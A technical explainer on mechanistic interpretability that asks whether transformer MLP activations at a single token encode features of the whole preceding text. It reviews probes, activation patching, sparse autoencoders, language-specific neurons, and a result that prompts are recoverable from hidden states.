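# Whether MLP activations at one token carry the features of the whole preceding text, and how to test it

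## What is stored where in a transformer, and what the question asks

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To do this, it computes one vector per layer at each position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, spend much of their time trying to find out what those vectors represent.

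Researchers very often draw conclusions about a whole text from the vectors at a single token, usually the last one. Whether they can do so depends on how a transformer spreads information over positions. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is French" or "the subject is plural", and most researchers take it to be a direction in activation space. The vectors at the last token may hold the features of everything before it, or most features may stay near the words that gave rise to them, with the model fetching them only when they are useful for a prediction.

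In its narrower form, the question is about MLP activations, the values of the hidden neurons in one of the two kinds of block in a transformer layer. Most published measurements are of a different vector at the same position, the residual stream, so it matters exactly how the two relate.

### One sentence through the network

If each word in "The dogs near the gate bark" is one token, the model should give a high probability to "bark" and a low one to "barks" after the first five tokens. The nearest noun, "gate", is singular, so a good prediction at position 5 depends on "dogs", at position 2, being plural.

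The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a table. "Gate" gets the same embedding in every text, so position 5 holds nothing about dogs yet. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector that the layers update at each position. Each layer adds to that vector twice, once from an attention block and once from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block.

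Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one attention head at position i as a weighted sum:

Σ α(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV, over positions j = 1, …, i

Here x(j) is the residual vector at position j as it enters the layer, W_OV is a learned matrix, and α(i, j) is a weight. To get the weights, the head computes a query from the vector at position i and a key from the vector at every position up to i. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and rescales the results so that they are positive and add up to 1. The sum stops at j = i, so no position receives anything from a later one, which makes the transformer causal.

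Suppose an attention head at "gate" (position 5) puts most of its weight on "dogs" (position 2). It then computes a vector from the residual stream at position 2 and adds it to the residual stream at position 5. That vector can include the information that "dogs" is plural. As *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) notes, the vector at a token can therefore encode more than the token's identity.

The MLP comes next. Call the residual vector m once attention has added its output. The MLP block computes

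n = g(m · W_in)

and adds n · W_out to the residual stream. The matrix W_in turns m into a longer list of numbers, g applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately, and W_out brings the result back to the original length. The list n is the vector of MLP activations, and its entries are the neurons. (Many recent models use a gated version with two input matrices, but both multiply the same m.) No other position appears anywhere in this computation. If a neuron at "gate" responds to a plural subject, it can do so only because attention, in this layer or an earlier one, has already brought the plural into m.

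*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that only attention could have brought the information about "dogs" to "gate". To apply it to the example, we run the model once with "dogs" and once with "dog", and compare the two runs at "gate", position 5. The embeddings at that position are identical. The MLP and normalisation, a rescaling that most current models apply before each block, both act on that position's vector alone. Identical inputs give identical outputs, so the first layer at which the runs differ at "gate" must be one where the attention output differs.

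The proof also splits that difference into three parts. One part comes directly from the changed word. Another comes from positions in between, such as "near", whose vectors have already changed. The rest comes from a shift in attention weights over words whose vectors have not changed. A feature can therefore reach the position a researcher examines indirectly, through a position between it and the feature's source.

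An attention head can draw only on residual streams at its own depth, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, so whatever the model works out at "dogs" in layer 20 reaches "gate" in layer 21 at the earliest. Information also doesn't move from later tokens to earlier ones. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in memory, called the KV cache, and reuses them instead of recomputing them. *Curved Inference* (2025) notes that with caching, earlier residual vectors stay fixed. The vectors at "dogs" will therefore never contain anything about the gate.

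Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the transformer as a recursion in which each layer's vector at position i depends on the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 to i. The last layer's vector at position i is used only to predict the token at position i + 1, because there is no later layer to attend to it. During generation, it affects later positions only through the token that the model picks. The same is true of the last layer's MLP activations, which affect the prediction only through that vector.

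### A ceiling on the MLP activations

Since n is a function of m, the MLP activations cannot hold more about the prefix (all tokens up to and including the current one) than m does. This is a case of the data-processing inequality from information theory. For any feature Y of the prefix,

I(Y; n) ≤ I(Y; m)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The reason takes one line: if two prefixes lead to the same m they lead to the same n, so n cannot separate anything that m runs together. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, state the inequality for any function of a representation.

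The activations therefore lack any feature that m lacks. They may also lack features that m has, because normalisation discards the overall length of the vector and a common choice of g, the ReLU, sets every negative value to zero. Finding a feature in the residual stream shows only that the MLP activations could hold it.

It also matters which residual vector someone has measured. A vector taken before the layer's attention block does not limit how much information about the feature n can carry, because attention may add the feature afterwards. The vector that leaves the layer is computed from m, as n is, so the inequality does not determine which of the two carries more information about the feature. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, applies the same inequality to the vectors at all positions taken together. Together they cannot gain information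 about the next token from one layer to the next, although a single position can gain it from the others.

### What "carry" can mean

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, but most people don't assume this when they say that a vector carries a feature. "Carries" has at least three meanings, and the same vector can carry a feature in one sense but not in another.

On the weakest reading, every prefix produces a different vector, so the vector in principle determines the prefix. The prefix is then called identifiable. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this is a mild assumption. They discuss BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, but the reasoning also applies here. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real-valued vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share exactly the same vector. If no two sentences do, the vector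 determines every feature of its sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this is awkward for their own field. BERT's vectors would contain the same information about a linguistic property as the original sentence, so asking whether they contain the property may not be a well-grounded question. The argument sets aside the finite precision of computer arithmetic, which limits how many prefixes can have distinct vectors.

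A more useful reading brings in the reader. A feature is decodable if a reader of stated, limited power can recover it from the vector on new texts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They fix a set V of allowed predictors and define

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V reaches when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any of them reaches without X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Their illustration is an encrypted message. With unlimited computation the ciphertext gives away as much as the plain text, but for a realistic reader it gives away almost nothing, and decryption creates usable information.

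The data-processing inequality fails for this quantity. A linear reader may recover from n a feature that it could not recover from m, because the nonlinearity has put existing information in a form that is easier to use. This adds no new information, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out for feature functions in general. The ceiling from the residual stream therefore applies to what is identifiable in the MLP activations, not to what a particular reader can decode from them.

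Neither reading involves the model's behaviour. A feature in a vector is used if changing it there changes what the model does at this position or a later one. Chen and colleagues base their analysis on the fact that a model can represent information internally without that information reliably constraining the output.

A small example from Chedid, with one addition, shows how the readings differ. Someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin gives A 80% of the time, and the other gives B 80% of the time. The prediction for the next toss depends on the history only through s, the number of As minus the number of Bs. After AAB, s is 1, the chance that this is the coin that favors A is 0.8, and the next toss is A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. ABA and BAA give the same probabilities.

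An imaginary model has a vector with two entries at each position. The first is s, and the second is the history written as a binary fraction, with 1 for A and 0 for B, so AAB becomes 0.110, or three quarters. The model's prediction depends only on the first entry.

- The whole history is identifiable. The fraction gives the sequence, and s settles how many Bs come at the end.
- Whether the first toss was A is decodable by a linear reader, since the fraction is at least one half exactly when it was. The model does not use it.
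- The fifth toss is identifiable too, but the fifth binary digit flips 31 times as the fraction runs from 0 to 1. In a long history a linear reader can do little better than name the commoner side. (That guess is right about 80% of the time, with no record of the fifth toss at all.)
- The balance s is identifiable, decodable and used.

Anyone who asks whether this vector "carries the whole prefix" can defend either answer.

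### Copied and joint storage

The word "diffuse" is also ambiguous. Researchers may use it to mean copied storage, where each of many positions holds the full feature. The language of a text is a plausible example, since "this is French" could be readable at almost every word. They may also mean joint storage, where reading the feature requires combining several positions.

An example of joint storage is the feature "both cities are in the same country" in a text that mentions two cities. The vector at each city's name may hold that city's country before any position has compared the two, so working out the answer requires both vectors. In a subtler case, the same vector at one position might mean different things in two texts, and a later attention layer would use other positions to resolve the ambiguity.

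Removing a single position distinguishes copied storage from joint storage. A copied feature survives the removal, but a joint feature is lost if that position held part of it. We would expect copied storage if each position held the whole text, whereas joint storage means that no single position holds the feature. Finding that a feature is "spread over the context" therefore does little to answer the main question until we know whether it is stored as copies or jointly.

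### Three accounts

On the whole-prefix account, one position holds the features of everything before it. Attention makes this possible, since every position has access to all earlier ones at every layer, but possibility is cheap. A better reason comes from training. Rofin and colleagues divide the training signal that shapes a given vector into three routes:

- Direct learning is the signal from the very next token, when the vector helps to predict it.
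- Pre-caching is the signal from later tokens, when later positions attend to the vector and predict better as a result.
- Circuit sharing is signal that does not pass through this vector at all, but still changes the weights that compute it, because the model uses the same weights at every position.

Circuit sharing favours the whole-prefix account. If tracking some property of the text is useful at one token, the same weights will tend to track it at other tokens, whether or not it is useful there. But shared weights can equally implement a rule that retrieves the property only when the current token requires it.

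That rule is central to the local-storage account, on which features stay near the tokens that gave rise to them and attention fetches them when needed. The keys and values at "dogs" remain in the KV cache, where every later position can read them. Copying the same facts into the vector at "gate", and into every vector after it, would use up space on information that may never matter. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a query as an implicit question about the preceding context, such as what the text said earlier about the entity now under discussion. If the model can retrieve this information whenever it is needed, it has little need to store it at every position.

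The selective-summary account says that a position holds a limited summary, chosen by what helps predict the next token and later ones. Chedid supplies the relevant concept, predictive sufficiency. A summary S is sufficient when

P(next token | whole prefix) = P(next token | S)

as with s in the coin example, which replaces the entire history without any loss to the prediction. The last layer's vector has to come close to this, because the prediction depends on nothing else. In earlier layers, pre-caching gives the model a reason to hold more than the next token requires.

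The weak point is that sufficiency requires a vector to contain certain information but does not require it to leave anything out. Chedid discusses an idealised objective, the information bottleneck, which rewards information about the next token and penalises whatever else the summary retains from the text. Ordinary language-model training minimises prediction error without this penalty, so any pressure to leave information out has to come from somewhere else, most plausibly from the vector's limited capacity.

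The accounts may be right about different features or different layers. For example, pre-caching cannot occur in the last layer, because no later position uses that layer's output.

### The tools

A probe is a small model, often just a linear function, that researchers train to predict a feature from activations. They record vectors for many labelled texts, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Success shows that this kind of probe can decode the feature, but not that the model uses it. Without controls, it may not even show that the vector holds the feature rather than something correlated with it. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. This is good advice for finding out what is identifiable, but researchers who want to know what is easy to read have reason to restrict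 the probe, and should say how they did so.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. A researcher runs the model on "The dogs near the gate", saves an activation, then runs it on "The dog near the gate" and replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one. If "bark" becomes more likely, the output depends on what was in that activation. Swapping the residual vector m also changes everything that bypasses the MLP, so only a swap of n itself tests the MLP activations. A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret, because later layers can attend to "dog" again and restore the original feature. The researcher has to run the model to find a swap's effect, because each block adds its output to the residual stream, but later blocks respond nonlinearly to the change. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this distinction.

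A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training balances reconstructing the vector accurately against keeping the number of active directions small. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction and try to work out what it stands for, so they don't have to choose the features in advance, as they do with a probe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer.

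*Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, a researcher's notes on the field's working assumptions, reports plenty of evidence that current SAEs do not break activations down into the correct units. SAEs also have a problem specific to text-wide features. A standard SAE processes each position separately, so to represent a property of a whole passage it has to activate the same direction at every token, and the sparsity penalty applies each time. At some tokens the SAE may leave the direction off because the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy, even though the model's activation vector still contains the feature.

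## Neurons and dictionary features that mark the whole text at one token

One neuron's activation at one token is sometimes enough to tell what language a text is in. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for such neurons in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, using seven open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small by today's standards, but the experiments measured the MLP activations themselves, which most later work on text-wide features did not.

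### Neurons that respond to a language

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that could use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron, so a high score means that neuron alone separates texts with the feature from texts without it.

For features of a whole text, "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" averaged each neuron's activation over the sequence and trained the probe on the averages. An average doesn't show whether a neuron marks the feature at every token. A neuron that fires only on French nouns also has a high average on French text, but its activation at a French verb wouldn't identify the language. For the neurons that the probes picked out, the paper therefore also recorded the activation at every token. Some of these neurons activate almost exclusively on tokens in French text, others on Go code or US patent documents. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter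 model responds to the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. "Return" has the same embedding in every language, so the difference must come from earlier tokens.

In Pythia models, attention and the MLP in each layer run in parallel on the same input. An MLP therefore gets information about preceding tokens only from attention in earlier layers, so the first layer's MLP activations depend only on the current token.

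To test whether the model uses these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues ablated them one at a time, fixing the neuron's activation at zero at every token to remove its information, and measured the model's loss (its prediction error). In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and had almost no effect on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models sometimes split a broad feature over several more specific neurons. I therefore would not take the smaller increase as evidence that larger models rely less on the language of a text.

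The German case is better documented. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, collected 10,000 activation values on German text and 10,000 on English text for each neuron in the 70-million-parameter model. They fitted a threshold to 16,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. Neuron 669 in layer 3 reached an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines the share of values classified as German that are from German text with the share of values from German text that are classified as German, and a perfect score is 1. The test compared only German and English, so we can't infer from the score whether the neuron would separate German from Dutch.

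Quirke and colleagues ablated the neuron by fixing it at its average value on English text, which preserves any constant contribution that later layers rely on. The loss on German text rose by more than 10%. They traced the effect along two routes:

- The neuron's output directly raises the probability of common German tokens.
- Neurons in later layers recognise particular German three-token sequences and help complete them, but only if the German neuron is active. On a set of sequences chosen because they depend on the neuron, ablating it more than doubled the loss.

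They also tracked the neuron across saved checkpoints. For a good part of training, the language could be decoded from the neuron even though the model hardly relied on it. The neuron had an F1 score of 0.9 by the 13th checkpoint, but ablating it at the 20th raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. The effect didn't pass 10% until around the 100th.

In total, 229 neurons reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Quirke and colleagues ablated them one at a time, and most of the ablations had no noticeable effect. The model may still have used these neurons, because if many neurons mark the same feature, the others can make up for the missing one. Most of the 229 also lost the feature again soon after acquiring it, so fewer may have marked the language at any one time.

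Both groups changed a neuron at every position at once, so their results show that the model uses the feature, but not whether the neuron's value at one token affects the prediction at that token or at later ones.

There is also some doubt about whether these neurons mark the whole text. Gurnee and colleagues report that many of the code neurons do not fire inside a code comment, even though the comment is in the same file. The French neuron fires on a French name in a text that is not French. These neurons seem more likely to track the kind of text around the current token, which usually matches the kind of text overall.

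### Features from a dictionary

A search for single neurons misses any feature that a model represents as a combination of neurons. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, no single neuron represents Arabic script. The closest neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small fraction of the text that activates it. Using an SAE, they nevertheless found a direction in the MLP activations that responds mainly to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this direction is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.

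The SAE's training data came from running the model on 40 million texts, taking the MLP activation vectors at 250 tokens from each, and shuffling the resulting 10 billion vectors together. The SAE trained on about 8 billion of them, with no information about which vectors came from the same text or in what order. Because this training treats each vector as a separate example, it can't find a feature if reading that feature requires vectors from two positions.

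Dictionary training doesn't reward a direction for staying active throughout a text, so if one does, the steadiness must come from the model's activations. This makes the text-wide features that Bricken and colleagues found fairly convincing, but it also makes failing to find such a feature only weak evidence that the activations lack one.

The features in their dictionaries differ in scope. A single-token feature fires on every instance of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word, and carries no information about the earlier text. A token-in-context feature fires on one token in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical prose. A context feature fires on most tokens in a kind of text, such as DNA sequences or base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Like context features, token-in-context features need information from earlier tokens, even though each is active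 at only a few positions.

The number of features of each kind depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary with 512 directions had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. A dictionary with 4,096 had three, of which one fired more on letters, another fired more on digits and the third responded to strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary with 16,384 had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts.

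This splitting may partly be an artefact of the sparsity penalty, which favours one narrow direction over two broad ones. Bricken and colleagues suspect that it also reflects how the model represents text. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add up what usually follows "the" and what usually occurs in physics. A dedicated direction for "the" in physics lets it predict the next token more precisely.

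Counting only the directions that stay active throughout a text underestimates how much information about the whole text each token holds. For example, the main Arabic feature is inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-", but another feature specific to Arabic script is active in exactly those places. A test should therefore check whether any active feature at a token indicates the property, rather than require the same feature to be active throughout.

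The DNA feature fits the whole-prefix account less well. It may miss the first few tokens of a DNA sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only feature active. In the SAE's decomposition, the MLP activations at that point therefore represent "this is DNA" and nothing about which bases came before. But the SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, they kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, so details of the sequence could be in what the SAE leaves out. The model also has little room for these details, since its residual vectors have just 128 entries.

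To test whether the model uses these features, Bricken and colleagues then subtracted the Arabic feature from the MLP activations at every token, and the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. This result is easier to interpret than the ablations in Pythia, because the model's only layer is also its last, where pre-caching cannot occur. The Arabic feature helps to predict the next token at almost every position in an Arabic text.

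As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of the model's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the resulting activations. Many of its features were single-token features. Some others fired on parts of recognisable contexts such as code, but the researchers could not make sense of them. The clear context features therefore seem to come from the model's training, not just from patterns in the data.

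### Where the model is in the text

The activations at one token can also encode facts about the preceding text that have little to do with its content, such as how long ago the last sentence ended. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found directions, or latents, that track such facts in SAEs for Google's 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 2B. They measured the residual stream, not the MLP activations.

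Sun and colleagues were studying dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. An SAE is supposed to produce directions that are rarely active, so dense latents might be an artefact. To check, they trained a new SAE on layer 25 activations after removing the subspace spanned by the dense latents. Hardly any dense latents appeared. When they instead removed a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. This suggests that the dense directions are part of the residual stream.

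To find latents that track position, they took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and computed how far the residual vector at each token points along a latent's direction. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between these values and the token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the values, so it detects any steady rise or fall, even if it isn't linear. They counted a latent as tracking position if ρ was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

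The threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks. Full stops and newlines also tend to occur together, so a latent that tracks one will correlate with the other. But the position latents stood out clearly from the rest, and individual examples behaved as expected. The latents that track paragraphs did not respond to newlines the researchers had inserted only as formatting, which suggests that the model represents real paragraph breaks and that the newline count is only a proxy for them.

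Latents for position in the sentence and paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Sun and colleagues note that the whole-text latents resemble "position neurons" from earlier work, so there is some precedent in neurons. As far as they know, the sentence and paragraph latents are new, so the only evidence for those is the residual stream result.

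A position latent reduces the earlier text to one number, the count of tokens so far in the current sentence. The count is twelve after any twelve tokens, and it restarts at each full stop.

The same study also describes context-binding latents, which stay active over long stretches of text but seem to mean something different in each text. They often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. In one text, a pair in layer 12 appeared to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along these directions while it generated text, and asked another language model which side of the pair the result matched. The second model rated about 4% of the results for this pair unclear when it was given examples of each side from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts.

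Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might still have one general meaning that nobody has put into words. But if their meaning does change, a reader with only the vector at one token might learn which of two topics is active without knowing what either topic is. The feature would then be a case of joint storage, even though the latent stays active over long stretches of text.

### Transcoders and circuits of neurons

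Since 2023, much of this research has moved from listing features to tracing circuits, the sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour. One tool for this is the transcoder, which, like an SAE, uses a large dictionary with only a few directions active at a time. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

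A transcoder's features describe what the MLP does with its input, so it needs no feature for a property of the text that is present in the input but doesn't affect the output. Transcoders are therefore useful for studying what an MLP computes, but less useful for finding everything its activations contain. Like a standard SAE, an ordinary transcoder works on one position at a time.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers turned to learned dictionaries partly because they had looked for neurons in the wrong place. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, after the projection back to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the MLP activations before that projection, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. This encourages features to align with individual neurons.

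They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences like the one about the dogs and the gate, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which a plural verb should follow. They estimated how much each neuron at each position contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb form, and kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. To check the circuit, they replaced every MLP neuron outside it with its average value and measured how much of the preference remained. In a second test, they replaced the neurons inside the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared.

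Circuits made from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those made from MLP outputs. With a better method for estimating contributions, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, comparable to what SAE features achieve. At least for this task, researchers can therefore study the MLP activations directly, without an approximation that leaves part of the model's computation unexplained.

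The circuit does not by itself show that the position before the verb carries the plural. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two separate parts of a circuit, so their method can in principle show at which positions the important neurons are. But the size of the circuit does not show this, and attention keeps running while they replace neurons, so it can still bring the plural from "secretaries" to the last position when it is needed there. The test also does not show what the other neurons hold, because a neuron that is irrelevant to the verb may carry other facts about the text.

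### From one copied feature to all of them

The language neurons are good evidence of copied storage, because the MLP activations at almost any token of a French text are enough to identify the text as French. Does it follow that they also hold everything else about the text?

The language of a text is unusually easy to copy. Choosing between 16 languages takes four bits, however long the text is, whereas a full record of the text grows with every token. Knowing the language also helps with nearly every prediction. Under all three accounts, then, a model should have the language available at every position, so finding it there doesn't favour the whole-prefix account. To favour that account, we would need a feature that matters at one point in the text, is irrelevant for the next few hundred tokens, and is still present at each of them.

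The methods are also more likely to find features that a model copies across tokens. Averaging over a sequence picks out neurons that are active for much of it, and an SAE trained on single vectors can find only what a single vector contains. A fact that stays at one earlier token will look like a local feature, and few people will count it as evidence against copying.

But Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard token-level SAEs recover mostly local, token-specific features because their training ignores the order of the text, not because language models lack broader ones. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and reserved 20% of the dictionary for high-level features. An extra term in the training objective pushed these features to be similar at neighbouring tokens and different across texts.

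The resulting features were smoother, as expected, because the training objective rewards smoothness. Probes provide better evidence. Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on the SAE features of the last 20 tokens of exam questions to predict the subject and which question each token came from. Their SAE did much better than standard ones on both tasks and about as well at predicting parts of speech, although its training had used no labels for any of these. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) criticizes even this method for having to reconstruct individual tokens, which still rewards surface detail, and proposes working with longer spans. Results from standard SAEs therefore probably underestimate how much text-wide information a position holds.

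One example from Bhalla and colleagues, however, suggests that activations at one token don't carry all the features of the preceding text. They joined a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita into one text. The most active high-level features changed with each passage, so during the genetics question they matched that question, even though the Newton passage was still in the prefix. Information about Newton may have survived in weaker features or in a form that the SAE missed. Still, the features that researchers call text-wide described the current passage in this example, much like the code neurons that switch off in comments.

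Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long individual features last, in the residual streams of the same two models. Let p(t) be how far the residual vector at token t points along a feature's direction. The persistence of the feature after τ tokens is

R(τ) = (A(τ) − B) / (A(0) − B)

where B is the average of p over all tokens and A(τ) is the average of p measured τ tokens after the feature was active. Suppose the average is 1, rises to 5 when the feature is active and is 2 fifty tokens later. Then R(50) is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or one quarter.

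Luo and colleagues found that persistence varies widely between features. Features faded faster in a control made by joining sentences from different documents than in ordinary documents, so something about a continuous document keeps them active beyond the sentence.

They then built an SAE that learns a persistence coefficient λ for each feature. Instead of using only the activation a(t) at the current token, it reconstructs the residual vector from a running state:

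h(t) = λ · h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) · a(t)

The state follows the current token when λ is close to 0, and changes slowly, averaging over many tokens, when λ is close to 1. Training favours a high λ only when carrying the feature forward helps to reconstruct later vectors. Most features ended up with short timescales, and a few had long ones. A probe using the slowest features predicted the current subject of the text nearly as well as a probe using features chosen with subject labels.

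We would expect this result if a model copied a few broad features and left most others near their source. But a feature may persist either because the model carries it forward or because later words provide fresh evidence for it. In a document about chemistry, for example, the next sentence is usually about chemistry too. The control with mixed sentences removes both causes at once, so it can't distinguish between them.

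The other weakness is that R(τ) follows a single direction, so a feature that seems to fade might only have moved to another direction once the relevant word has passed. For example, "the current word is a city" could become "a city came up earlier". If the information is instead absent from the residual stream at a later token, the MLP activations there cannot hold it until attention brings it back.

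## Recovering the exact prompt from hidden states

The vector at the current position almost certainly still depends on an earlier word, even when that word seems to have faded from the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts give a transformer different residual vectors at their last token, except in cases that have probability zero. A map that never sends two inputs to the same output is called injective. Injectivity makes the prefix identifiable from a single position, which Pimentel and colleagues had defended only as a mild assumption, and only for BERT.

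The paper, which Nikolaou and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, also describes an algorithm that recovers the exact text of a prompt from a model's hidden states (its residual vectors). The two results support the whole-prefix account less strongly than they appear to, because the theorem concerns the weakest sense of "carry" and the algorithm reads the vectors at every position, not just the last.

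### Why two prompts almost never collide

Let r(s; θ) be the last layer's residual vector at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. Suppose that the vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length. Someone draws the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, and trains the model for any finite number of gradient descent steps of size between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

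s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all pairs of prompts up to the maximum length. The vectors need only four entries, and each layer needs only one attention head.

The proof keeps two prompts fixed and treats the weights as the variable. Take "The dogs near the gate" and "The dog near the gate", and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly at the weights where h is zero, so we need to know how much of the space of possible weights these weights fill.

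The answer depends on h being real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and the exponential function are real-analytic, and so is anything built from real-analytic functions by adding, multiplying, composing, or dividing by something that is never zero. A transformer with a smooth activation function consists entirely of such operations. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve in a plane. For example, sin x is zero only at isolated points. The ReLU is not real-analytic because it has a kink at 0, so it can be zero for every negative input without being zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues found that all 18 models they surveyed, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, use real-analytic activation functions.

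One set of weights for which the two vectors differ is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, the proof sets the weights in every block to zero, so that embeddings pass through unchanged, and gives the two tokens different embeddings. The example prompts both end in "gate" and differ at position 2, so the proof uses weights that make one attention head at "gate" attend almost entirely to position 2 and copy what distinguishes "dogs" from "dog".

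The set of weights that makes these two prompts collide therefore has measure zero, so a random draw lands in it with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and each collides with probability zero, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

Training might still move the weights into the collision set. A gradient descent step moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. The step could land in the collision set with positive probability only if it mapped a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. This can happen only where its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it scales volume, is zero. The determinant is also real-analytic, and it is positive when all weights are zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible and can't reduce a region's volume to zero.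 The same argument applies to each later step, whichever batch it uses.

The result does not hold for every possible model. Giving two tokens the same embedding by hand, for instance, creates a collision. The proof covers training with plain gradient descent, but most developers use variants of Adam, which rescales each step. The proof also assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, as GPT-2 does.

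The assumption about positions matters. Llama and Mistral encode position by rotating queries and keys, which changes the attention weights but not the vectors that attention adds up. If a prompt is one token repeated, those vectors are all the same, and because the attention weights add up to 1, the sum doesn't depend on how many there are. The prompts "no" and "no no no" therefore have identical hidden states at their last token, whatever the model's parameters. In practice, these models usually put a special start token before the text, which makes the hidden states differ.

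### The search for collisions

The theorem guarantees only that the distance between two vectors is not exactly zero. To measure it in real models, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text and a collection of Python code. They compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all, and looked for distances below 10⁻⁶. They found none. The closest pairs were this far apart:

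| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 (14B, 4-bit weights) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

(Elsewhere the paper puts the last-layer minimum for Llama-3.1-8B at 1.274, so the exact values are uncertain, but both are far above the threshold.)

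The distances grow with depth. Prompts don't necessarily become easier to tell apart, because these are raw distances and residual vectors usually get longer with depth too.

These tests are also less informative about earlier text than the number of pairs suggests. Two prompts sampled at random differ in nearly every word, including the last few, so recent words alone could explain why their vectors differ. The closest pairs the researchers inspected were almost identical pieces of code, one with extra line breaks at the end.

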